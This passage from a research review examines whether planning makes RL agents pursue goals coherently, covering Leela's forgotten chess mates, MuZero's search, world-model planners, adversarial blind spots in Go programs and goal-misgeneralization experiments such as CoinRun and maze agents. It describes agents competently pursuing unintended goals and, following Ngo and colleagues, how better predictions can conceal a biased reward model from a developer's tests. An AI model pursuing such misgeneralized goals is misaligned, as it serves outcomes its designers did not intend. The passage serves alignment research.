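On 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, the earlier layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to compute the change in the network's activations that strengthens its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Pushing the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half their typical size, made the network play more boldly. It then found the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the setting.

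On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of comparable size helped much less.

This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that steering works only by stopping the network from overriding solutions it has already found. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had previously found the solution. Bold moves succeed far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so steering towards boldness would raise the score even if the network had computed nothing useful beforehand.

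Sandmann and colleagues address part of this worry. They tested whether the features are just proxies for captures, checks and sacrifices, and three of the four features related to safety worked better than that would predict. They also tried steering as early as layer 2. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the final layer, so the early change seems to work mainly by weakening what the final layer does. They don't know exactly how the network implements the preference, and they ran these causal tests on only one network, though several other Leela networks also forget solutions.

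### A preference about moves

The forgotten mates don't fit the description of the network as a coherent planner with a slightly different objective, to win while taking few risks, though many of its quiet moves do. Checkmate ends the game, so forcing mate in two is less risky than retreating and letting the opponent continue. An agent that scored plans by the safety of their outcomes would therefore give up the queen to force mate.

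The preference seems instead to depend on how moves look. Sacrifices usually lose and quiet moves are usually fine, so a heuristic against sacrifices works well in most games. Here it conflicts with look-ahead. The network's plans do influence its choice of move, but sometimes too weakly to decide it. An agent may therefore plan correctly and still fail to pursue the goal that the plan serves.

This also limits what researchers can infer from finding a planner inside a network. The experiments of Jenner and colleagues succeeded on puzzles selected because the network solves them, so its look-ahead and final choice agree. On the forgotten puzzles, much the same machinery is present, but the network behaves differently.

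### Imperfect imitation, rare failures and the full engine

To test whether the network copies a search that is itself too cautious in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on every puzzle with its original settings. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the correct move was the most visited in 99.4% of these puzzles. Training would therefore have rewarded the correct move if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did.

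The failures are still a kind of imperfect imitation, and training would leave them in place because it lowers the average loss, which the final layer helps to reduce. Compared with layer 13, the final layer halves the loss on the solved puzzles, from 1.03 to 0.52, but raises it on the forgotten ones, from 1.72 to 2.22. Over the two sets together, the average falls from about 1.21 to 0.98, even though these puzzles are full of sacrifices. A network can therefore imitate a planner well on average when look-ahead only partly controls its moves.

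The steering results imply that the network forgot the solutions to only about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles in the general set. That is roughly 4.5% of the puzzles but around two fifths of the network's mistakes. The set of 8,648 is a poor guide to how often this happens in normal play, because it comes from a large collection that the researchers had filtered for difficulty. The failures also follow a pattern, in that the network tends to play safe when winning requires a sacrifice. Someone who knew this could set up positions where it would keep failing, which would be much harder if its errors were random.

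The full engine corrects most of the mistakes. When the search can evaluate 8 positions, it plays the correct move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92.0% with 128 positions and 99.1% with 2,048. The search makes the candidate moves on its internal board, so it can compare their value estimates, which the network alone never does. The network's bias toward cautious moves still slows the correction. With 8 positions, the search solves 75.3% of the forgotten puzzles if it takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the output.

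Leela as a whole therefore pursues the win much more reliably than its network does, although the search also depends on the network's outputs. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the long search used in training favoured another move over the winning one. In most of these, the network rated the position after the winning move as lost, and the search gave that move few visits.

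## What built-in search adds in unfamiliar situations

Leela's search can correct its network's mistakes because it has the rules of chess and mostly reliable scores for the positions it reaches. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no reliable way to predict or score the results of its actions. MuZero is a good case to study because it has to learn how to predict and score results, while its designers wrote the search that combines the two.

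If planning makes agents coherent, the effect should be clearest in agents with built-in search, such as MuZero. MuZero has separate outputs for predictions and scores, and it applies the same scoring procedure in every situation, whereas the Sokoban network's goal is hard to separate from the way its paths grow.

### One decision by MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which uses three learned functions. An encoder turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy and an estimate of the rewards still to come, called the value.

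To choose an action, MuZero runs a series of simulations. Each one starts from the current situation and moves down a tree of imagined actions. At each hidden state $z$ it takes the action with the highest score:

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average return of earlier simulations that took action $a$, $N$ is the number of those simulations, and $c$ is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function predicts the result and the prediction function estimates its value. MuZero uses this estimate to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it favours the action the search visited most.

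Suppose an agent at a junction has run nine simulations, eight to the left and one to the right. The average return is 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, and the policy gives left 80% and right 20%. Left then scores $0.5 + 1.25 \times 0.8 \times 3/9 = 0.83$, and right scores $0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.2 \times 3/2 = 0.98$, so the next simulation goes right. If the policy had given left 99% and right 1%, left would score 0.91 and right 0.62, so the search would go left again even though right has the higher average return. The learned policy therefore strongly influences which plans the search considers.

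During training, MuZero runs its model along recorded episodes and adjusts it to better predict rewards, values and the search's own choices, but not what the agent will see. The 2019 paper calls this aim value equivalence, since the model only has to get the values right.

MuZero scores its plans and represents the scores explicitly, so it meets the first two conditions in the argument from planning to coherence. But the scores come from learned functions, so MuZero may rank different outcomes highest in a new situation, even though the scoring formula stays the same.

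### Searching in mazes the agent had never seen

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured what search contributes to MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Atari games and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. An agent that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. An agent that searched throughout training but used only its policy in the test reached 90.3%. So in familiar environments, the policy kept most of the benefit of search without searching during the test, although that search was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

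Hamrick and colleagues also tested generalization in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man whose mazes a program can generate. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that. They attribute the drop to prediction errors that accumulate along longer imagined paths.

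Replacing the learned model with an accurate simulator of the game helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent could achieve by training on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator was accurate, the remaining errors came from the learned values and policy.

An experiment in familiar environments shows how much the search depends on the policy. The researchers replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and does not use the policy. Performance fell sharply with any amount of search, even with the accurate simulator. In Sokoban, the agent used five steps of this search to try all five available actions, then took the one with the highest value. It did substantially worse than an agent that followed its policy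 without searching.

This result is some evidence against the view that an agent gets better at pursuing its goal the more it acts on predicted outcomes. The breadth-first agent compares the outcomes of all its options by one standard, while MuZero mostly considers actions it has already learned to favour. But an agent has little experience of the results of actions it rarely takes, so its value estimates for them are often wrong. A search that picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick an overestimate.

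The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose ten routes are each worth 5 points, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 6.5 points. With 1,000 such routes, it will be about 8.2. More search therefore gives the agent more chances to be misled, unless its scores are accurate or something restricts the search to options it can score well.

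Hamrick and colleagues infer from this that search can't do much if the values and policy don't generalize to new situations, but that if they do generalize, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all. Their evidence shows that adding search to an agent is not enough to make it pursue the same outcome competently in a new maze. It doesn't set a limit on what search can do, because it is from 2020 and mostly concerns games with full information.

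### How habits get into the transition model

The policy's restriction of the search may be useful because MuZero's model is most accurate for what MuZero usually does. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on Breakout and two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the error in the model's predicted total reward as

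$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\left(r_{t+k}-u_t^k\right)\right|,$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward that the real environment gives, $u_t^k$ is the model's prediction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The errors were close to zero for short sequences of the agent's usual actions, but they grew with the length of the sequence and with how unlikely the agent was to choose it.

Models from early in training also made large errors in valuing the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in the two control tasks. An agent can't use search to find a better policy if its model gives that policy the wrong value. He and colleagues confirmed this by letting the search choose actions without guidance from the policy and scoring plans by random play inside the model. This worked to some extent for pole balancing, though much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely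 in the other two environments.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising MuZero's loss also makes the model's values correct for the policy that collected the training data. The result covers only that policy. To guarantee optimal planning, a model would need correct values for every deterministic policy, including ones the agent has never tried.

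An agent in an unfamiliar situation may need to take actions it rarely took in training, and its model is least reliable at predicting the results of those actions. So a planner can repeat old behaviour even if it has no habit of choosing it, because its model predicts the results of other actions badly.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, found a related problem in a range of current transition models. They trained the models on recordings of experts doing a task, then gave a planner a different goal in the same environment. In the Push-T task, for example, an expert pushes a block into position. The new goal, Avoid-T, is to move around without touching the block. Each position and each movement appears in the recordings, but many combinations of position and movement are rare, because an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it.

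If experts almost always take the same action in some situation, a model can predict their recordings well without using the action it is given. Let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to $s'$, and let $\pi$ be the expert's policy. Such a model learns something close to

$$T^\pi(s' \mid s)=\int T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da,$$

which predicts what will happen if the expert acts as usual. A planner that uses it to evaluate moving away from the block may get a prediction that the agent moves closer. To test for this, Nam and colleagues changed the action while keeping the situation fixed. The models' predictions changed less in the regions where the experts' behaviour was most one-sided. This doesn't prove that the predictions there were wrong, but it is what we would expect if the experts' goal had influenced the transition model.

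Changing the goal caused failures in every kind of model the researchers tested. Some failures came from processing images, so the researchers also trained models that received the exact positions of objects. With these models, planning did as well as before or better when the new task only required moving through free space, but it did worse whenever the task required precise contact with an object. A planner may therefore be able to switch goals in some parts of its environment but not others, even though its search procedure accepts any goal.

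### A fixed objective that fails at a distance

In the failures so far, predictions and scores are hard to separate. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a planner that predicts well and still moves away from its goal. It uses LeWorldModel, a transition model that is also among those in AnyGoal, in an environment with two rooms joined by a door. The agent gets an image of the goal and encodes it as a vector $z_{\text{goal}}$, called an embedding. It then imagines 300 sequences of actions, each covering 25 steps, keeps the 30 best and generates new ones from them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The best sequence is the one with the lowest cost,

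$$\text{cost}=\lVert \hat z_T-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the embedding predicted for the end of the sequence.

The agent reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Its predictions remained good for at least 75 steps, so the main problem was its cost function, the distance between embeddings. This distance rises with real distance at first, then levels off at about 80 units and falls slightly beyond about 120. Far from the goal, the agent can therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures, it finished further from the goal than it had started.

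Singh replaced the cost function and left the trained network unchanged. One new cost function decodes the agent's position from the embedding and measures the distance to the goal. Another is a small network trained on recorded episodes to estimate how many steps apart two situations are. The table gives success rates for goals 100 steps away, for both a reproduction of LeWorldModel and the original developers' released weights.

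| Planning cost | Reproduction | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The learned cost function did best on the reproduction, even though it measured spatial distance less accurately. It gave values 24% higher to pairs of positions on opposite sides of the wall than to equally distant pairs in the same room, so it partly captured how hard it is to get from one position to the other. On the original weights, the simpler cost function did better. The original model's imagined states differed more from real ones, and the learned function performed poorly on them, even after Singh included imagined states in its training.

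These are large effects, but they come from one environment, with 50 episodes per test and one training run per set of weights. Singh also claims that across four sets of weights, success at long distances rose as predictions became less accurate. The reported figures don't quite support this, because prediction errors are available for only three of the four sets, and the least successful of those three isn't the most accurate.

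This agent has a single explicit, fixed objective and searches hard for plans that satisfy it, but it still fails the test of persistence whenever the goal is far away. A fixed objective makes an agent pursue a place coherently only if the objective keeps ranking places correctly. The repair, however, is a good example of the retargeting that Wentworth hoped for, and it was possible because the designers had made the objective a separate part.

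Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that most planners that generate their own intermediate targets rely on those targets even when they are impossible to reach. Adding a learned check that rejects unreachable targets improved the performance of several kinds of planner.

### Better predictions with the wrong reward

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that improving an agent's transition model can make some failures worse. They consider an agent with a learned transition model, which predicts what its actions will do, and a separate learned reward model. Better predictions should make the agent less likely to act incompetently in a new situation. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions also help the agent plan towards the wrong outcome,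 which increases goal misgeneralization.

Suppose an agent trained in mazes where every door was red. Its reward model assigns 0.4 to a blue door and 0.9 to a red vase, although the designers would assign them 1 and 0. In a new maze, one route leads to a blue door and another to a red vase, and the agent has a 0.9 chance of completing whichever route it takes. Its crude transition model correctly estimates 0.9 for the route to the door but only 0.3 for the route to the vase. The agent multiplies each estimated probability by the learned reward and takes the route with the higher product.

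| Transition model | Reward model | Score for blue door | Score for red vase | Choice | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | Biased | 0.36 | 0.27 | Blue door | 0.9 |
| Accurate | Biased | 0.36 | 0.81 | Red vase | 0 |
| Accurate | Correct | 0.90 | 0 | Blue door | 0.9 |

The agent switches to the vase once it gives that route more than a 0.4 chance of success. Until then, the crude model's error hides the error in the reward model, and a developer who tested the agent might think its reward model was fine.

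The crude model helps only because its error happens to make the wrong route look bad. The error could just as easily have made the route to the door look bad, and the agent would then have gone to the vase from the start. So the argument shows that better predictions can increase goal misgeneralization, but not that they usually will. This is more worrying for an agent that keeps improving, because accurate predictions remove the errors that happened to stop it from pursuing whatever its reward model scores highly.

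Hamrick and colleagues' simulator results are partly consistent with this. Accurate predictions improved play in new mazes, but with enough search, errors in the values and policy began to lower the score. The lower score was a loss of competence, and the experiment did not test whether the agents had started to pursue a different outcome.

Ngo and colleagues describe a policy as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their first example is PlaNet, an agent that generates action sequences, predicts where they lead and adds up the rewards predicted by a separate reward model. PlaNet meets their definition if its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

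### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Go programs search using the exact rules, so their mistakes can't come from the transition model. The strongest programs combine a neural network with tree search and play far better than any human, yet researchers have trained much weaker opponents to beat them. The best-known strategy leads the program to form a ring of stones, which it evaluates as safe until it is too late to save the ring. Human players have learned to win the same way. Longer searches make the programs harder to beat but have not removed the weakness.

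Search corrects an error in the policy if the value estimates are accurate for the positions that follow, as in most of Leela's forgotten puzzles. If the estimates are wrong for one kind of position, they may be wrong for all the similar positions in the tree, and then the search cannot detect the error until it reaches moves where the loss is obvious. The program's goal is the same when this happens, because it still chooses the moves it scores as most likely to win. An opponent who knows where the scores are wrong can use this to defeat it.

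### Learning when and how to search

MuZero runs its search before every move, but an agent can also learn when searching is worthwhile. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave agents a choice between a fast reactive policy and an A* planner with an accurate model. The reactive policy consisted of four networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. A separate controller learned when to use each, based on the agent's distance to the goal, its recent choices and a measure of the networks' uncertainty.

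Reacting took one unit of time per step, while planning and carrying out $k$ steps took $k+\alpha k$ units, with $\alpha=0.5$. A ten-step plan therefore took 15 units, so reacting was better if it achieved as much in fewer than 15 steps. In a small Sokoban-like task, the controller, which chose between reacting and planning, used an average of 24.3 units in total, compared with 44.7 for the best agent that always planned and 133.0 for one that always reacted. It reacted 44.4% of the time and made long plans the rest of the time.

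Labiosa and Hanna then let the reactive networks keep learning from the planner's actions. In all three environments where they tried this, the agent eventually stopped planning. Training an agent to plan can therefore produce one that no longer does, much as Hanna and Corrado's optimal policy no longer requires thinking.

The planner and the reactive networks had the same destination here because the experimenters gave it to both. But when the situation changes, the agent will return to planning only if its signals show that it needs to. If all four networks output the same wrong action with high confidence, the controller may not switch to planning, and the planner's objective will then have no effect on what the agent does.

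In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) let agents learn how to search as well. A Thinker agent typically takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned transition model before each real one. At each imaginary step, it chooses which action to try next and whether to return to the present situation. It can learn to search systematically, to try a few promising routes or to ignore the model. In Sokoban, such an agent solved 94.5% of levels, while an agent trained with the same algorithm but without imaginary steps solved 56.7%.

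Imaginary steps earn no reward, so the agent benefits from imagining only if it leads to better real actions. For this reason, the designers describe the objectives of planning and acting as aligned. Both are trained on the same objective, but this doesn't establish what internal objective the agent applies to its imagined routes.

### What can be predicted from a plan

Observers can read a Thinker agent's imagined routes, which should make the agent easier to predict. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four agents in Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model. The DRC, which learned to plan without such a model, represented implicit planning, and IMPALA, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, represented agents that don't plan. For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict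 the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if it got all five right.

The network predicted MuZero correctly 40% of the time when given only the current situation and action. Adding the route that MuZero's search had visited most raised this to 87%, and Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. Adding the internal activations of the DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

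Chung and colleagues also predicted what the DRC and IMPALA would do by running them for five steps in a learned model of the game. This worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans, including for IMPALA, which has no plan to read. An agent that only reacts can therefore be very predictable to someone who can copy it and simulate its surroundings, so being easier to predict doesn't necessarily mean that explicit planners have clearer intentions. When the researchers made the models of the game less accurate, action predictions based on plans generally held up better than those based on simulation.

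Poor predictions of an agent's actions don't show that it has no plan either. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the DRC's computation, which action it would take one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes without access to that computation. The DRC's plan attaches directions to squares of the board, and it is often unclear which planned path the agent will follow first. Someone could therefore know where every box will go and still be unable to predict the next five moves.

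Even a perfect prediction of the next five moves would not show which goal a planner has, because the door-seeking and red-seeking planners simulate the same routes and take the same steps in every training maze.

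## Which goals agents pursue in mazes they were not trained on

An experimenter has to put an agent in a maze where the doors aren't red to tell whether it seeks doors or red things. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) reports similar tests in several video games. Some feature of the level that always accompanied the reward in training no longer did so in the tests. These were the first demonstrations of deep reinforcement-learning agents that keep their skill in a new situation but use it to pursue the wrong outcome.

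These agents had no built-in search and no memory of earlier steps. Because they were not designed to plan, the way their goals generalize is a useful baseline for judging what planning adds.

### Keeping the skill but missing the goal

In CoinRun, an agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. The coin still had some influence on them, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

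In a maze game, a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It's hard to call this a mistake, because the target in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward could have been for either.

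An agent in a third game earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. The goal-switching agent does something similar when it fetches a key it doesn't need, and a language model made a similar detour in Arghal and colleagues' gridworld experiment.

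The CoinRun agents also had two standards at once, because their policy moved them right while their value estimate favoured being next to a wall. The estimate was high near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before it did so. A planner that scored positions by this estimate would probably have stopped the agent at the wall. The agent would then have had a single standard, but not the one its behaviour had followed before, and neither standard concerns the coin.

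Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can happen without it. Competently pursuing the wrong outcome is therefore not evidence that an agent plans.

### Telling a goal-seeker from a fixed device

An agent that ends up in the wrong place may be pursuing another goal, or it may be lost. To tell these cases apart, Langosco and colleagues used a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The test describes a system either as a device, which follows a fixed table that gives a move for each immediate context, or as an agent, which usually makes the best move towards some goal. The test then uses Bayes' rule to assess which description better explains the system's path.

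In the gridworld version, the device's context consists of its last move and the kind of square ahead of it in that direction. The observer doesn't know the table and has to learn it from the path. If the device has been in context $c$ on $n_c$ earlier occasions and made move $i$ on $n_{c,i}$ of them, the probability that it makes move $i$ again is

$$\frac{n_{c,i}+1}{n_c+4},$$

since there are four possible moves. An agent with goal $u$ makes the best move with some unknown probability, and the observer averages over all values of that probability. If there is exactly one best move at each step, a path of $T$ moves, of which $T^+$ are best, has probability

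$$p(\text{path}\mid u)=\frac{1}{3^{\,T-T^+}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

The observer averages this over the possible goals, and starts with even odds between agent and device.

Take a corridor five squares long, with a passage leading up from its middle square. Beyond it, narrow passages branch off to four balloons, which are the possible goals. A system starts at the left end of the corridor and moves right, right, up, up, right, right, up, up, which takes it to the red balloon. At every turn, it could also have gone straight on. The device description has to explain the path from these contexts:

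| Context | Moves made there | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | right | 1/4 |
| Last move right, empty square ahead | right, up, right, up | 1/4 × 1/5 × 2/6 × 2/7 = 1/210 |
| Last move up, empty square ahead | up, right | 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 |
| Last move up, red balloon ahead | up | 1/4 |

The product, 1/67,200, is the probability of the path for a device of this kind. It is low because the same context leads to different moves. For an agent that wants the red balloon, all eight moves are best, so the path has a probability of 1/9. With four equally likely goals, the agent description gives the path a probability of at least a quarter of that, or 1/36. The odds are therefore more than 1,800 to 1 in favour of an agent.

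Suppose the system walks four squares to the right, meets the wall and walks back. A simple table in which the system keeps going until it meets a wall, then turns round, explains this path well. The device description gives the path a probability of 1/4 × 1/20 × 1/4 × 1/20, or 1/6,400. Every balloon lies through the passage in the middle, so only four of the eight moves are best for any goal. The agent description therefore gives the path a probability of 1/51,030. The probability that the system is an agent is now about 11%.

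Langosco and colleagues checked the test on paths they had scripted in a 20×20 grid. The test gave a probability above 99.9% of being an agent both to a walker that went straight to the goal and to one that went straight to the goal's former location. It gave 6.7% to a third walker, which had memorised one route and moved at random until it happened to meet that route. This confirms that the test can distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill, but because no trained network produced the paths, it doesn't show how often networks fail in each way.

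A system can pass the test, and so count as an agent, without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go program. Even without tree search, the network is much easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its weights. They also describe a version of the test that allows the agent to change goals, provided it does so rarely.

### A score for goal-directedness

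The agent-or-device test gives the probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a given goal predicts what a policy does. If $U$ is a utility function that represents the goal, the score of policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

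Here $D$ ranges over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information each decision depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. For each level of success at pursuing $U$, the set $\Pi_U$ contains the most random policy that achieves that level. The score measures how much better the agent's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it pursues $U$ at the best-fitting level than by guessing at random.

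In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it always goes towards the cheese, the model predicts every move and the score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its moves are just as predictable. When there are only two options, an agent therefore gets the same score for pursuing either one. Suppose an agent in a new maze has to choose between a blue door and a red vase, and takes the vase nine times in ten. It scores 0.37 for pursuing red things and also 0.37 for pursuing doors, because it avoids doors so reliably. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

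The score also depends on how hard a goal is to reach by accident. In a small gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each version. The score for the true reward fell as the target grew, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. They also used an algorithm to find the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behavior. The score for that function stayed high because the agents always went to the nearest target squares, as if only those squares were rewarded, so the best-fitting goal was narrower than the true reward.

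In the training mazes, where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" get the same score. The measure describes behaviour in a particular range of situations, so its value can change when the situations do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might tell true goals from spurious ones by checking which still predict behaviour after such a change. Doing this well requires testing many agents on many objects they never saw in training.

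### One score for each object

Brown and Young (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents were convolutional networks, which process images by applying small filters across them. Each agent moved around randomly generated 8×8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, and losing 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The objects were black, red or blue, and each was a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

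They trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made 96 copies of these agents and trained each copy on a second object, which was red or black. Their main analysis uses these 108 agents. For some later results they added agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes for each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first. Training had rewarded only one object at a time, so it did not directly constrain these choices. An agent might have wandered about or chosen in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

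To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. In its simplest form, the model is

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. If an agent chooses A over B with probability 0.73, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the scores differ by about 1. If it also chooses B over C with probability 0.73, A's score is about 2 higher than C's. The odds of A over C should then be 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. This requires more than the absence of cycles. An agent that chose A over C only 60% of the time would still rank the objects consistently, but no set of scores could reproduce all three probabilities.

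Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in an average of 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding pairs where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were also fairly close to the observed ones, so the scores capture the strength of the preferences as well as their direction.

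Shape usually mattered more than colour in the agents' choices, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, while one trained on a red diamond gave more weight to red. Black mattered least, perhaps because the walls were also black. An agent trained to reach a red cross had therefore learned to prefer both red objects and crosses to different degrees, rather than to pursue only red crosses, only red objects or only crosses.

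### Goals from earlier training

Agents trained on two objects in sequence kept some preference for the first object's features. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The two-stage agents showed the same pattern on average. This persistence of preferences through further training is different from persistence within an episode.

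When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross valued crosses much less if it had first trained on another red object.

Brown and Young explain both effects with a small model of learning. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level. Suppose for simplicity that all features start at 0, are learned equally fast and don't affect each other, and that training stops when the goal is worth 2.

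| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of the earlier goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Training on the red cross doesn't change the values of blue or diamond. In the last row, the red cross is already worth 1 before that training begins, because it is red. Training only has to add another 1, which it divides between red and cross. The earlier goal ends up worth more than the new one, even though the most recent training never rewarded it.

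In the full model, agents learn features at different speeds, and the features influence each other. The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and predicts their choices from their training history alone. Its average error was 0.151, measured in KL divergence (the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities). Assigning every option equal probability gave an error of 0.368, while fitting separate scores to each agent's own choices gave 0.092. When Brown and Young removed all but the last stage of training from the model, the error rose to 0.204. Ignoring only the order of the stages raised the average error slightly, to 0.153.

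The fitted model also predicts that an agent trained on a red cross will value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red one, and a red ring about 25% as much, if we ignore the values that features have before training. These predictions are for one type of network. The researchers trained each agent from only one random starting point, and convolutional networks are known for relying on shape, so other networks might favour different features.

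### What consistent choices leave open

The agents made consistent choices although nobody gave them a planning procedure. A fairly simple mechanism could produce this. Suppose the network steers the agent towards each visible object with a strength that depends on the object's shape and colour, and the agent usually goes to the object with the greater strength. An observer could use those strengths as scores to predict choices between new pairs of objects. The network would not need to predict where any route leads or compare outcomes.

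Brown and Young did not test whether their agents plan internally. The agents might do so even though their networks are ordinary convolutional ones, since Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet that played Sokoban. The experiment therefore shows that agents can choose consistently without a planning procedure written by the designers or an architecture made for planning, but not that they can do so without planning.

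Neither Brown and Young nor Langosco and colleagues compared planning and non-planning agents with the same training and the same test objects, so their results don't show whether planning would have made the choices more consistent. If the non-planning agents already reached about 90%, planning could not have improved much on this particular measure.

The scores also average over 100 mazes for each pair. An agent might take whichever object is closer in most mazes and still reach crosses more often than rings overall. Its average preferences would look stable even though the outcome it pursued changed from one maze to the next. Researchers have to look at individual mazes to see this.

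### Cheese when it is near, the corner when it isn't

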